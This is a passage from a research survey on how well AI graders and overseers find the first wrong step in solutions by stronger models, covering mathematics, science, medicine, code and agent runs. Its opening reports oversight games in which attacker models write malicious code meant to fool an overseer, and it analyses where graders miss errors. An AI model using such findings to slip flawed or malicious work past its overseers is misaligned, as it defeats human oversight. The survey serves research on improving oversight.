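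The slopes varied greatly between games. In one debate test, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became little or no better at misleading them. In the code game, general ability helped attackers much more than overseers. For a 400-point gap in general ability, predicted success ranged from 9% to 52%, even with a chain of intermediate models that could each oversee the next.

The code game is the closest of the four to error checking, and it partly contradicts the results on mathematics. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their malicious code worked, but their working programs were no more likely to fool the overseer than those by weaker models. Engels and colleagues note that many of these programs would have been obviously malicious to a person, so the task may have been too simple to show a difference.

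These curves describe contests against a deliberate opponent, so they can't predict how often a grader will find the first wrong step. They suggest, though, that no single curve will fit every task. Their flat sections resemble what Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems, where a grader's extra ability made little difference.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies plots how often graders locate the exact first wrong step against the capability gap. Zhou, Lu, Zhu and their colleagues measured verdicts, and Pandit and colleagues measured locations but reported results by solver only for individual steps. A direct test would need several solvers working on the same problems, human labels for their first errors, and graders from different families whose ability to solve those problems is known.

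Researchers could make a first estimate from the *ProcessBench* solutions, which come from twelve solvers and already have human labels. They could calculate a grader's location rate separately for each solver on each of the four problem sets. The 2,221 flawed solutions would average about 46 per group, giving a margin of error of up to 14 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall as steep as the one from 68% to 17%, but not to trace a gradual decline.

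## Why graders miss or misplace errors, and what better prompting recovers

A grader can fail to locate an error by accepting the solution or by naming the wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often each happens when eight graders, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, read physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 107 flawed solutions, the graders missed the error 38% of the time, named the right step 26% of the time, named a later step 21% of the time and named an earlier one 15% of the time.

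### Repeating the solver's reasoning

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examined flawed olympiad proofs that gpt-oss-120B had accepted. One proof combined inequalities invalidly. (A simple mistake of this kind is to subtract 0 < 5 from 1 < 2 and conclude that 1 < −3.) The grader repeated the argument in its review and declared it valid. Qwen2.5-72B did the same with GPT-4o's false claim about primes in the earlier example.

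A likely reason is that language models continue the text they are given, so after reading a fluent derivation they tend to repeat it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares this to anchoring in people, where information keeps influencing a judgment even after it has been discredited. Similarly, a wrong draft can lead a model to make similar errors in its later reasoning, even if it has correctly rejected the draft.

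One remedy is to hide the solution during part of the check. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight models checked their own solutions in two ways. They first judged each solution with the full text in view. In the second method, they wrote questions about the solution's facts and calculations, answered them without seeing the solution, and then compared the answers. The second method raised the overall catch rate only from 55% to 59%, with the acceptance rate unchanged at 89%. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen-14B's catch rate rose from 21% to 52%, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 77% to 54% as it stopped rejecting so many correct solutions.

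### Filling gaps without saying so

In another proof from Naik and colleagues, the solver left a case analysis incomplete. The grader made up the missing justification and accepted the proof.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, has a simpler example. One puzzle includes a rule that anything with the properties "operational" and "dispensers" is also "controlled". QwQ-32B derived "controlled" from the two properties without citing the rule. A formal checker rejected the step because the conclusion doesn't follow from the two properties alone, but the language models that graded it marked it valid.

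This gap is harmless, since the rule was available and the conclusion was true. It wouldn't count as an error under Yeadon and colleagues' definition. Filling gaps becomes a problem when the missing argument doesn't exist. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes such cases for ProofGrader, a grader based on OpenAI's o3. When a proof relied on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated this as missing justification and gave partial credit, although the false claim invalidated the whole method. But ProofGrader was not lenient overall, since it scored 10.8% of solutions over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low.

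### Overlooking what is missing

Unlike a false statement, a missing one isn't visible in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for people and models. They started with AI-written explanations of moral judgments about 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text. They left some explanations intact and altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

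Participants caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations, so some of the 39% probably reflects general suspicion. Six models that can read images showed the same pattern, catching 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions.

Asking the same question again recovers only some of the omissions a grader misses. In a separate test with five calls per explanation, the grader caught omissions in 28.4% of calls and caught 42% of them at least once. If every omission had the same independent chance of detection, five calls would have caught 1 − 0.716⁵ = 81% at least once. Instead, the grader missed most omissions in all five calls and caught the rest in about two-thirds of calls on average.

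Changing the question helps much more. Park and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three kinds of error, and the third added an instruction to check for a missing premise. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Intact explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
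| General question | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Definitions of the three errors | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Definitions plus a check for omissions | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Defining the kinds of error in the prompt more than doubled the share of omissions the grader caught, without causing more false alarms. The extra instruction raised that share by another 11 percentage points, but the grader then flagged half of the intact explanations. An overseer should therefore tell the grader what kinds of error exist without pushing it towards one kind. This requires knowing the kinds in advance, as the researchers did because they had planted exactly the three that the prompt defined.

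Graders overlook omissions in mathematics as well as in moral explanations, where readers may find a missing premise too obvious to state. In one graph theory problem from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, a solution left out the necessary assumption that the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the solution's structure and gave it 0.9 out of 1. *QEDBENCH* also reports that some graders described a fatal error correctly and still gave generous marks. Asking those graders for the first wrong step would at least record that they had found an error.

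### Naming a symptom instead of the source

A grader may also notice that a solution has gone wrong but blame a step that only inherited the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example about what damages the insulin-producing beta cells of a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe genetic risk and immune cells, and step 5 mentions beta cells that produce furosemide, a diuretic drug. A grader that checked the steps in order chose step 5, where the mistake became obvious, although the error began at step 2.

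When Yeadon and colleagues gave their graders the correct final answer, the share of missed errors fell from 38% to 17%, but the share of flags placed on a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. The graders may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped before reaching the first error.

First errors are also hard to locate in the work of agents that use tools. On *AgentProcessBench*, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but had a first-error accuracy of only 65.8%. The researchers suggest that one early mistake can cause many later ones, which makes the first mistake harder to find than its effects.

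### Why length hurts

False alarms add up over a long solution, as noted earlier, and a simple formula shows how much harder this makes late errors to locate. Suppose a grader reads the steps in order and stops at the first one it thinks is wrong. It flags each sound step with probability f and the faulty step with probability t. If the first error is in the k-th step, counting from 1, the grader has to pass k − 1 sound steps and then flag the faulty one. Its chance of locating the error is

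P = (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ · t.

With f = 0.05, t = 0.7 and k = 10, P = 0.95⁹ × 0.7 = 0.44, so a grader that recognizes the faulty step 70% of the time locates the error less than half the time. The table shows P as a percentage for three graders.

| Position of the first error | f = 5%, t = 70% | f = 5%, t = 90% | f = 1%, t = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Step 10 | 44 | 57 | 64 |
| Step 20 | 26 | 34 | 58 |
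| Step 40 | 9 | 12 | 47 |

If the error is at step 1, only better detection helps. If it is at step 40, reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% per step makes the grader five times as likely to locate it, while raising the detection rate to 90% makes little difference.

The formula assumes that f and t are the same at every step and that the grader's decisions are independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people inspect reasoning, found that 44% of the tool's false alarms had spread from an earlier step. In one case, the tool misjudged a true statement about sums of consecutive integers, then flagged 18 steps in a row. Clustering makes the formula too pessimistic, because 18 false alarms in one solution spoil only that solution. If only 56% of false alarms arose on their own, an f of 5% would be effectively about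 2.8%, and the chance at step 10 would be 54% instead of 44%.

The assumption that t is constant can fail too. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system that diagnoses failed runs by coding agents, located 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those near the middle, whereas the formula predicts that early errors are the easiest to locate. According to the researchers, a run with an early error never visibly changes from right to wrong, because everything after the error follows the same flawed plan.

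Yeadon and colleagues tried a procedure close to the one the formula describes. They showed graders one step at a time, hid the later steps, and took the first step a grader flagged as its answer. The location rate fell from 26% to 20%. False alarm rates differed widely between graders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 18% of the correct solutions, and Fable 5 accepted 97%. For ten-step solutions, those rates would correspond to an f of about 16% and 0.3%, respectively.

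Besides the false alarms, the share of missed errors rose from 38% to 42%. It should have fallen, because a grader that makes a separate decision at every step has more chances to reject a flawed solution. Hiding the later steps therefore seems to have lowered t as well, presumably because those steps help to expose a mistake by showing its consequences.

Even when the graders saw whole solutions, better error detection would have helped them more than fewer false alarms. In 15% of the flawed solutions, which typically had about a dozen steps, they flagged a step before the first error. In the other 85%, they named the right step less than a third of the time.

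### What targeted prompts recover

Naik and colleagues asked how capable a grader needs to be to judge an olympiad proof. They compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The AI-written proofs came from three human-graded datasets. On the two that used a seven-point scale, only full marks counted as correct. Graders saw no reference solution and judged whether each proof was correct without having to identify a wrong step.

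Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs caught) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference between smaller and larger models came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models missed at an average rate 13.3 percentage points higher. On correct proofs, the two groups differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent. They gave the same verdict three times on a smaller share of proofs, by up to 25 points.

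Prompt wording affected even the frontier models' grading. A prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation made all the graders reject more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. But on *Hard2Verify*, asking for a label on every step made most critics more lenient, so the effect probably depends on how strict the instructions are rather than on step-by-step evaluation itself.

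The researchers then looked for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors it had missed. They took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and revised prompts until, for nearly every proof, at least one prompt led the grader to the described error. A separate call to gpt-oss-120B decided whether the grader's objection matched the description.

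The search produced twelve prompts, several of which target the failures described above:

- *Logic Chain Verifier* asks what each claim depends on and whether it follows. It caught the invalid combination of inequalities.
- *Proof Repair* asks the grader to fix the proof and to reject it if it needs any changes. It caught the incomplete case analysis, and it makes use of the tendency to fill gaps by treating each repair as evidence of an error.
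- *Strict Grader* tells the model to pretend it knows little mathematics, quote a few sentences at a time, and fill in nothing itself.
- *False Lemma Verifier* asks for a small counterexample to every lemma in the proof.

gpt-oss-120B found 137 of the 140 errors with at least one of the twelve prompts. With the best single prompt, *Extreme Skeptic*, it found 108. Verdicts often differed between prompts, and those from *Strict Grader* and *False Lemma Verifier* differed on 51% of the problems.

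### Was the ability there all along?

Naik and colleagues conclude that the smaller models mostly have the mathematical ability they need but fail to use it under general prompts. The *Extreme Skeptic* result supports this, because a grader that rejected every proof without reading it would have been unlikely to describe the right error in 108 of 140 cases.

The figure of 137 out of 140 is much weaker evidence, because an error counted as found if any one of the twelve prompts found it. An overseer with a new proof would have twelve reports and no way of knowing which to believe. Some prompts also raised many false alarms, and the worst rejected 37.3% of correct proofs. Even if each prompt independently rejected only 10% of correct proofs, 72% of correct proofs would be rejected by at least one prompt.

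The labels are also uncertain, because Naik and colleagues inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 descriptions. Even if all 15 were right, as many as 18% of the full set could plausibly be wrong. The grader also judged whether its own objections matched the descriptions, and it might have been too lenient. And the described error did not have to be the first one in the proof, so 137 out of 140 does not measure how often the grader found the first error.

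The prompts may also fit these particular proofs too well. Claude Code had instructions to keep them general, but *False Lemma Verifier* warns specifically about the sizes of the pieces left after removing an edge from a star-shaped tree, apparently a mistake from one of the 140 proofs. With the same prompts, gpt-oss-20B reported errors in 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of these reports matched the descriptions, so gpt-oss-20B correctly identified about 117 of the 140 errors and Qwen3.5-35B about 76. Either Qwen3.5-35B lacked the ability to identify the remaining errors, or these prompts did not bring it out.

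A second experiment gives better evidence because it also scores graders on correct proofs. Claude Code searched for the combination of prompts with the highest balanced accuracy, and the researchers chose among the best candidates using 400 further examples. The resulting ensemble runs one general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favorable.

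The ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the ProofBench dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with single prompts. The share of proofs that it judged the same way in all three runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used only gpt-oss-120B as the grader and proofs from a different dataset, so this improvement can't come from memorizing the test.

Graders with similar balanced accuracy can still miss different shares of flawed proofs, which matters to an overseer. On the dataset used for the search, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of flawed proofs, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed only 5%.

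The variety of the prompts seems essential. Running the best single prompt twelve times worked less well, even with the voting threshold chosen after seeing the results. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Using different models may add variety in the same way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking whether AI agents' work met set criteria. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding.

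Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, have the grader write a justification for each possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair these justifications are, rechecking the promising or uncertain ones more often, and the method produces a final score. This improved agreement with expert scores by 26.4% over ProofGrader and reduced the grading error by 14%. The human-made test set has only 48 solutions to six problems, and its errors are planted.

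These improvements are in verdicts and scores, not in locating the first wrong step. Naik and colleagues also did not report results separately for each solver, so it is unknown whether varied prompts prevent the drop in catch rate that other researchers found with stronger solvers.

### Tracing a symptom back to its source

Wang and colleagues, who described the diabetes case, propose a method called PRO for finding the source of an error. It needs no training and works in three stages:

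1. The grader asks two questions about each step: whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the grader splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. The first problem that remains is the provisional answer.
3. The grader lists up to five possible sources, including the provisional answer. It rewrites each one, checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses the most likely source.

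In the diabetes case, this procedure led back to step 2.

An ordinary forward check stops at the first step that lacks support from what comes before. The first stage of PRO also stops if a step doesn't support the next one, so it never stops later than the forward check. Wang and colleagues prove this, but it follows directly from adding a second reason to stop. The earlier stop can still be in the wrong place, because the second test can also flag sound steps.

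The table compares PRO with GoV, a method that only checks forward, using the same four models as graders. The GSM8K solutions are those in *ProcessBench*. MedReason is a set of 450 medical solutions, half of them with a planted error. The first two pairs of rates are percentages, and the F1 scores are calculated from them.

| Test set and grader | Acceptance, GoV → PRO | Location, GoV → PRO | F1, GoV → PRO |
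|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 94.8 → 94.3 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B | 97.4 → 90.7 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 82.1 → 83.2 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 86.8 → 87.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 93.3 → 92.8 | 68.6 → 70.5 | 79.1 → 80.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 → 71.1 | 27.6 → 40.0 | 41.2 → 51.2 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-72B | 80.4 → 72.4 | 28.9 → 38.2 | 42.5 → 50.0 |
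| MedReason, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.1 → 48.9 | 33.8 → 42.2 | 43.0 → 45.3 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.3-70B | 88.4 → 86.7 | 12.4 → 27.1 | 21.8 → 41.3 |

The average gain in F1 is under one point on arithmetic and about ten points on medical reasoning. On medical reasoning, though, all four graders also rejected more correct solutions, so they may have located more errors partly because they were stricter. Even with PRO, no grader located more than 42.2% of the medical errors.

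A synthetic arithmetic task shows more clearly how the benefit depends on length. With Llama-3.3-70B as the grader, the forward method scored 99.4 on the shortest problems and PRO scored 98.4. On the longest, the forward method scored 46.6 and PRO scored 56.5. PRO helped more on longer problems, where errors had further to spread, but its score still fell by more than 40 points.

Most of the benefit seems to depend on the final comparison of candidates. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the location rate was 56.3% without any of the three additions (the look-ahead test, the splitting and the comparison), and it fell to 44.9% with only the first two. This was apparently because looking ahead exposed problems without identifying their source.

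Wang and colleagues did not vary the strength of the solver. The GSM8K solutions came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, many of them smaller than the graders, and the MedReason errors were planted. The results therefore don't show whether PRO works when the solver is stronger than the grader.

### Giving the solution a clearer structure

Samanta and colleagues' method, Thought-ICS, changes the form of the solution by having the solver write one thought at a time, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. The same model is then told that its final answer is wrong and asked to name the first faulty thought by number. For comparison, the researchers joined the same thoughts into one unnumbered text and asked the model to quote the passage where the error began.

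They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Their main measure was how often the text before the named error was free of mistakes. Depending on the model, this happened in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered thoughts and 17% to 67% with unnumbered text. The measure is more lenient than the location rate because it also counts answers that name a step before the first error, so a grader that always named the first thought would score 100%.

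Much of the advantage comes from being able to cite a step by number. With unnumbered text, 26.9% of answers were unusable, for instance because the quoted passage didn't appear in the solution, compared with 0.8% with numbers. Among solutions where both methods gave a usable answer, models with at least 14 billion parameters named a place after the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% without. For smaller models, numbering gave no clear benefit on this comparison. Most benchmarks already number the steps, so their graders have most of this advantage.

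Models still named later steps that followed from the error, although the prompt asked for the step where it began. In one problem, Qwen-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. At step 3, it decided to measure the gap along an arbitrary direction perpendicular to the lines, which generally gives the wrong distance. When told that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4 as the error, where it had chosen a particular direction. It tried again from step 4, but kept the flawed plan and failed. It then named step 3, restarted from there, and got the right answer, 7.

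The reference labels came from three Claude models, not people. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases, and when no two agreed, the researchers used the middle of the three chosen steps. The labels are good enough to compare two formats on the same solutions, but the absolute rates are less certain.

Knowing that the answer is wrong also removes a large part of the grader's task. When the models had to judge their own first solutions without this information, the most common kind of check caught 88% of gpt-oss-120B's wrong solutions but only 15% of Qwen-7B's. In every test the grader was also the solver, so there was no capability gap, and the method remains untested on a stronger model's solutions.

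## Finding the first error in science, medicine, code and agent work

In mathematics, a grader can in principle check every step from the text alone. A step in a medical argument may depend on facts that the solution doesn't state, and a step by an AI agent may depend on what a website returned. Graders usually locate fewer errors outside mathematics, except in formal logic.

### Persuasive errors in science

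*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions with expert notes on their errors. Four datasets each cover one area: graduate-level science, problems that apply theorems, medicine, and Python programs. The fifth combines surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. The graders were GPT-4o, o3-mini, two Claude Sonnet models and Llama-3.3-70B. These models date from late 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

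The science set, GPQA Diamond Plus, contains 191 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a correct and a flawed solution. GPT-4 Turbo drafted flawed solutions that argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then rewrote or edited 165 of the 198 drafts. They were instructed to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet and check the calculations, and to give each flawed solution one clear first error. The set therefore imitates deliberately misleading solutions from a solver with more expertise than the grader.

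The table compares these results with those on the medical set. A Claude model decided whether each grader's description of the error matched the expert's. The expert had described the first error on the science set, but what was wrong with the argument in general on the medical set. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Science: acceptance | Science: catch | Science: names first error | Medicine: acceptance | Medicine: catch | Medicine: names the error |
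|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1 | 92.1 | 65.4 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini | 55.5 | 95.8 | 61.8 | 100 | 78.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7 | 95.8 | 53.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 74.9 | 41.0 | 98.4 | 47.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.2 | 68.1 | 31.4 | 100 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| One clinician | – | – | – | 91.9 | 44.4 | 34.4 |

On the science questions, o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions but identified the right error in fewer than two-thirds. It also rejected 44% of the correct solutions. The habit of comparing answers, described earlier, would explain both results. Every flawed solution here ends in a wrong answer, so a grader can reject it without finding the error.

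In some of the missed cases, the location of the first error may be a matter of opinion. When Recchia and colleagues showed a model both the correct and the flawed solution, the first error it named matched the experts' choice in only 73.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the experts in 65.4% of cases without seeing the correct solution, which is within the margin of error of the 73.8% figure.

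### Medicine, law, language and code

The medical solutions contain natural errors that GPT-4 Turbo made on exam questions. The researchers chose the questions so that it got about 80% of them wrong. The graders had the opposite problem here, accepting almost every correct solution but also many flawed ones. They may have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-4 Turbo, as similar models often do.

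The best models beat the individual clinicians used for comparison, but that comparison is weak. Two clinicians, who spent a median of 29 minutes per question, chose the same answer only 61% of the time. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither gave the official answer, and the researchers left these questions out of the scores. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between British and American practice. In the more recent medical tests of PRO described earlier, no grader located even half of the planted errors.

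For surgery, law and Lojban, graders judged every sentence instead of looking for the first error. Human experts clearly beat all the models only on Lojban, where an expert correctly explained 86.7% of the flawed sentences, compared with 71.5% for the best model, o3-mini. In law, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly explained 81.9%, a lawyer 58.7% and o3-mini 45.9%. A grader's rank in one field therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

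Errors in code are easier to confirm because a test can prove a program wrong. One program in the set should print the three greatest heights from a list of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before. An AI argued that the skipping was unnecessary but harmless. However, if the top heights are 900, 900 and 800, the skipping makes the program print only two numbers instead of three.

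A failed test doesn't identify the faulty line, however, and the study didn't measure whether graders could find it. On whole programs, o3-mini gave the right verdict 97.2% of the time, close to a human programmer's 98.4%. When an argument about a program reached the right verdict for bad reasons, it was much harder to explain what was wrong with the argument. o3-mini identified the expert's objection in 23.6% of these cases, and a second programmer did so in 26.4%. Because people agreed so rarely, a low score is weak evidence that a grader is poor.

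### Newer graders on science and logic

*LSR-Ben*, the 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests more recent graders on finding the first wrong step. Fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote its 3,595 solutions, which cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees labelled each solution and exchanged arguments when they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators reached no majority or had marked a solution with a wrong answer as correct.

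The table shows results without extended thinking. The last three columns divide the flawed solutions by where the grader placed the error, in percent.

| Grader | *ProcessBench* F1 | *LSR-Ben* F1 | Too early | Right step | Too late or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 24.3 | 51.3 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 40.2 | 18.1 |
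| Kimi-K2 | 75.2 | 49.1 | 22.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 54.4 |

Every grader did worse here than on mathematics. Smaller models did worse still: Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 36.7, Qwen3-4B 29.3 and Llama-3.3-70B 22.3. Blind guessing could score about 9 on solutions of this length. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5 to 58.9 and Qwen3-32B to 45.4, but Gemini-3.8-flash only to 64.4.

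The change of subject doesn't fully explain the drop. *LSR-Ben* solutions average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as those in *ProcessBench*, and some of the solvers are much stronger. Length seems to matter a lot. Across the nine fields, the average number of steps correlates with Gemini-3.8-flash's F1 at about −0.8. The grader did best on inductive reasoning (F1 of 76.0, average of 10.7 steps) and worst on deduction (48.3, 21.1 steps), though nine fields are too few to separate length from other differences. Sun and colleagues did not report results by solver, so the effect of a capability gap between solver and grader can't be isolated.

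Training on mathematics transferred poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B nearly matched DeepSeek-V3.2 on *ProcessBench* but trailed it by 18 points on *LSR-Ben*, where the Qwen model missed 72.5% of the errors that came from wrong background knowledge. VersaPRM, a much smaller reward model trained on a wider range of subjects, scored almost as well as the 72B model on *LSR-Ben* despite being far behind it on mathematics.

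GPT-5.5 had a different weakness, naming a step before the labelled error in 42% of the flawed solutions. Some of these steps may contain real errors that the annotators missed or considered too minor. But GPT-5.5 also reported errors in 27% of the correct physics solutions and 35% of the correct biology solutions, so at least some are probably false alarms.

### Formal proofs with a known error

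Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, removed the uncertainty about labels by using proofs that a program can check line by line. In their PL3 task, each line of a proof derives one formula from at most five others. A line might derive B from "A" and "A implies B". The researchers took 300 proofs by automatic theorem provers, added irrelevant premises to some lines, and corrupted 53 of the proofs, for example by negating a line's conclusion. They then used the program to confirm that each corrupted line was wrong.

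The next table gives percentages. The acceptance rates are estimates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Grader | Acceptance | Catch | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96 | 98 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 98 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96 | 91 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 64 |
| o3 | 89 | 75 | 52 |
| o3-mini | 38 | 89 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 100 | 2 |

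GPT-4.1 caught every flawed proof only because it rejected almost every proof. The best graders located about nine errors in ten, although half of the proofs have more than 71 lines. Outside one family of very long proofs, the strongest models' accuracy depended little on length. Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance rate explains why. If false alarms are independent, accepting 98% of correct 72-line proofs implies roughly one false alarm per 3,000 lines, so errors near the end are almost as easy to locate as those near the beginning.

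These results don't show whether a weak grader can find a strong solver's errors, since a program wrote the proofs and the researchers planted the errors. A negated conclusion may also be easier to spot than the mistakes language models make. With only 53 flawed proofs, the differences between neighboring graders are uncertain.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's solution is a record of actions such as searches, tool calls and messages to a user. *AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 such records from five models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. The tasks include answering questions from Wikipedia, researching topics on the web, calling software tools and handling customer requests. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of them.

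Even the best grader was much worse at finding the first error than at labelling steps. Smaller models scored lower on both measures.

| Grader | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
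| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

First-error accuracy also counts it as correct when a grader flags nothing in a run with no error, so it is easier to score well on than the location rate. The published step counts suggest that at least a fifth of the runs have no error, so a grader that never flagged anything would score at least 20%. Credit for these runs may explain how Llama-3.2-3B scores 37.5% despite mislabelling most steps.

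### When a step is wasteful, recoverable or wrong in hindsight

Suppose an agent has to book a flight. At step 1 it opens a page that no longer exists. At step 2 it misreads a price, and at step 3 it rereads the page and corrects itself. At step 4 it books a non-refundable evening flight. At step 5 the user mentions having to arrive by noon, and the task fails.

Step 1 was wasteful, but the agent couldn't have known that the page was gone. Under the *AgentProcessBench* rules, such a step is neutral. The rules also allow for exploration, because an agent often has to try something to learn how a website or tool works. Graders find neutral steps difficult to judge and often label them helpful. For example, whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found.

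Step 2 is the first error under these rules, even though it did no harm. The mistake affects the labels of later steps only until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

The booking in step 4 caused the failure, but whether it was a mistake is debatable. It was reasonable if the user had given no deadline, and careless if the agent should have asked. Unlike a false line in a proof, a booking can't be undone. Sending an email or deleting a file creates the same problem.

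An overseer who wants to know why the task failed would care more about step 4 than step 2. Researchers who study failure attribution therefore look for the decisive error instead of the first error. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

### Attributing agent failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this definition with a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For a failed run, let Z(t) be 1 if the run would still fail after someone corrected the mistake at step t, and 0 if it would succeed. The decisive error is at

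t* = the smallest t for which Z(t) = 0.

Whether correcting a mistake would make a failed run succeed depends on what happens after the correction. If a run contains two unrelated mistakes, either of which is enough to make it fail, correcting only one doesn't help, so neither counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later actions are corrected too. But then correcting an early harmless mistake also leads to success, so the definition no longer separates harmless mistakes from fatal ones. In practice, annotators have to judge which mistakes were serious enough to count.

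Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and discussed these to settle them. The best method in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Newer models do much better, but they still miss about half of the decisive steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 126 of the runs. It left out 58 runs from a hand-built system, which differed in format and typical length. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. Showing the grader the record one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake, rarely helped.

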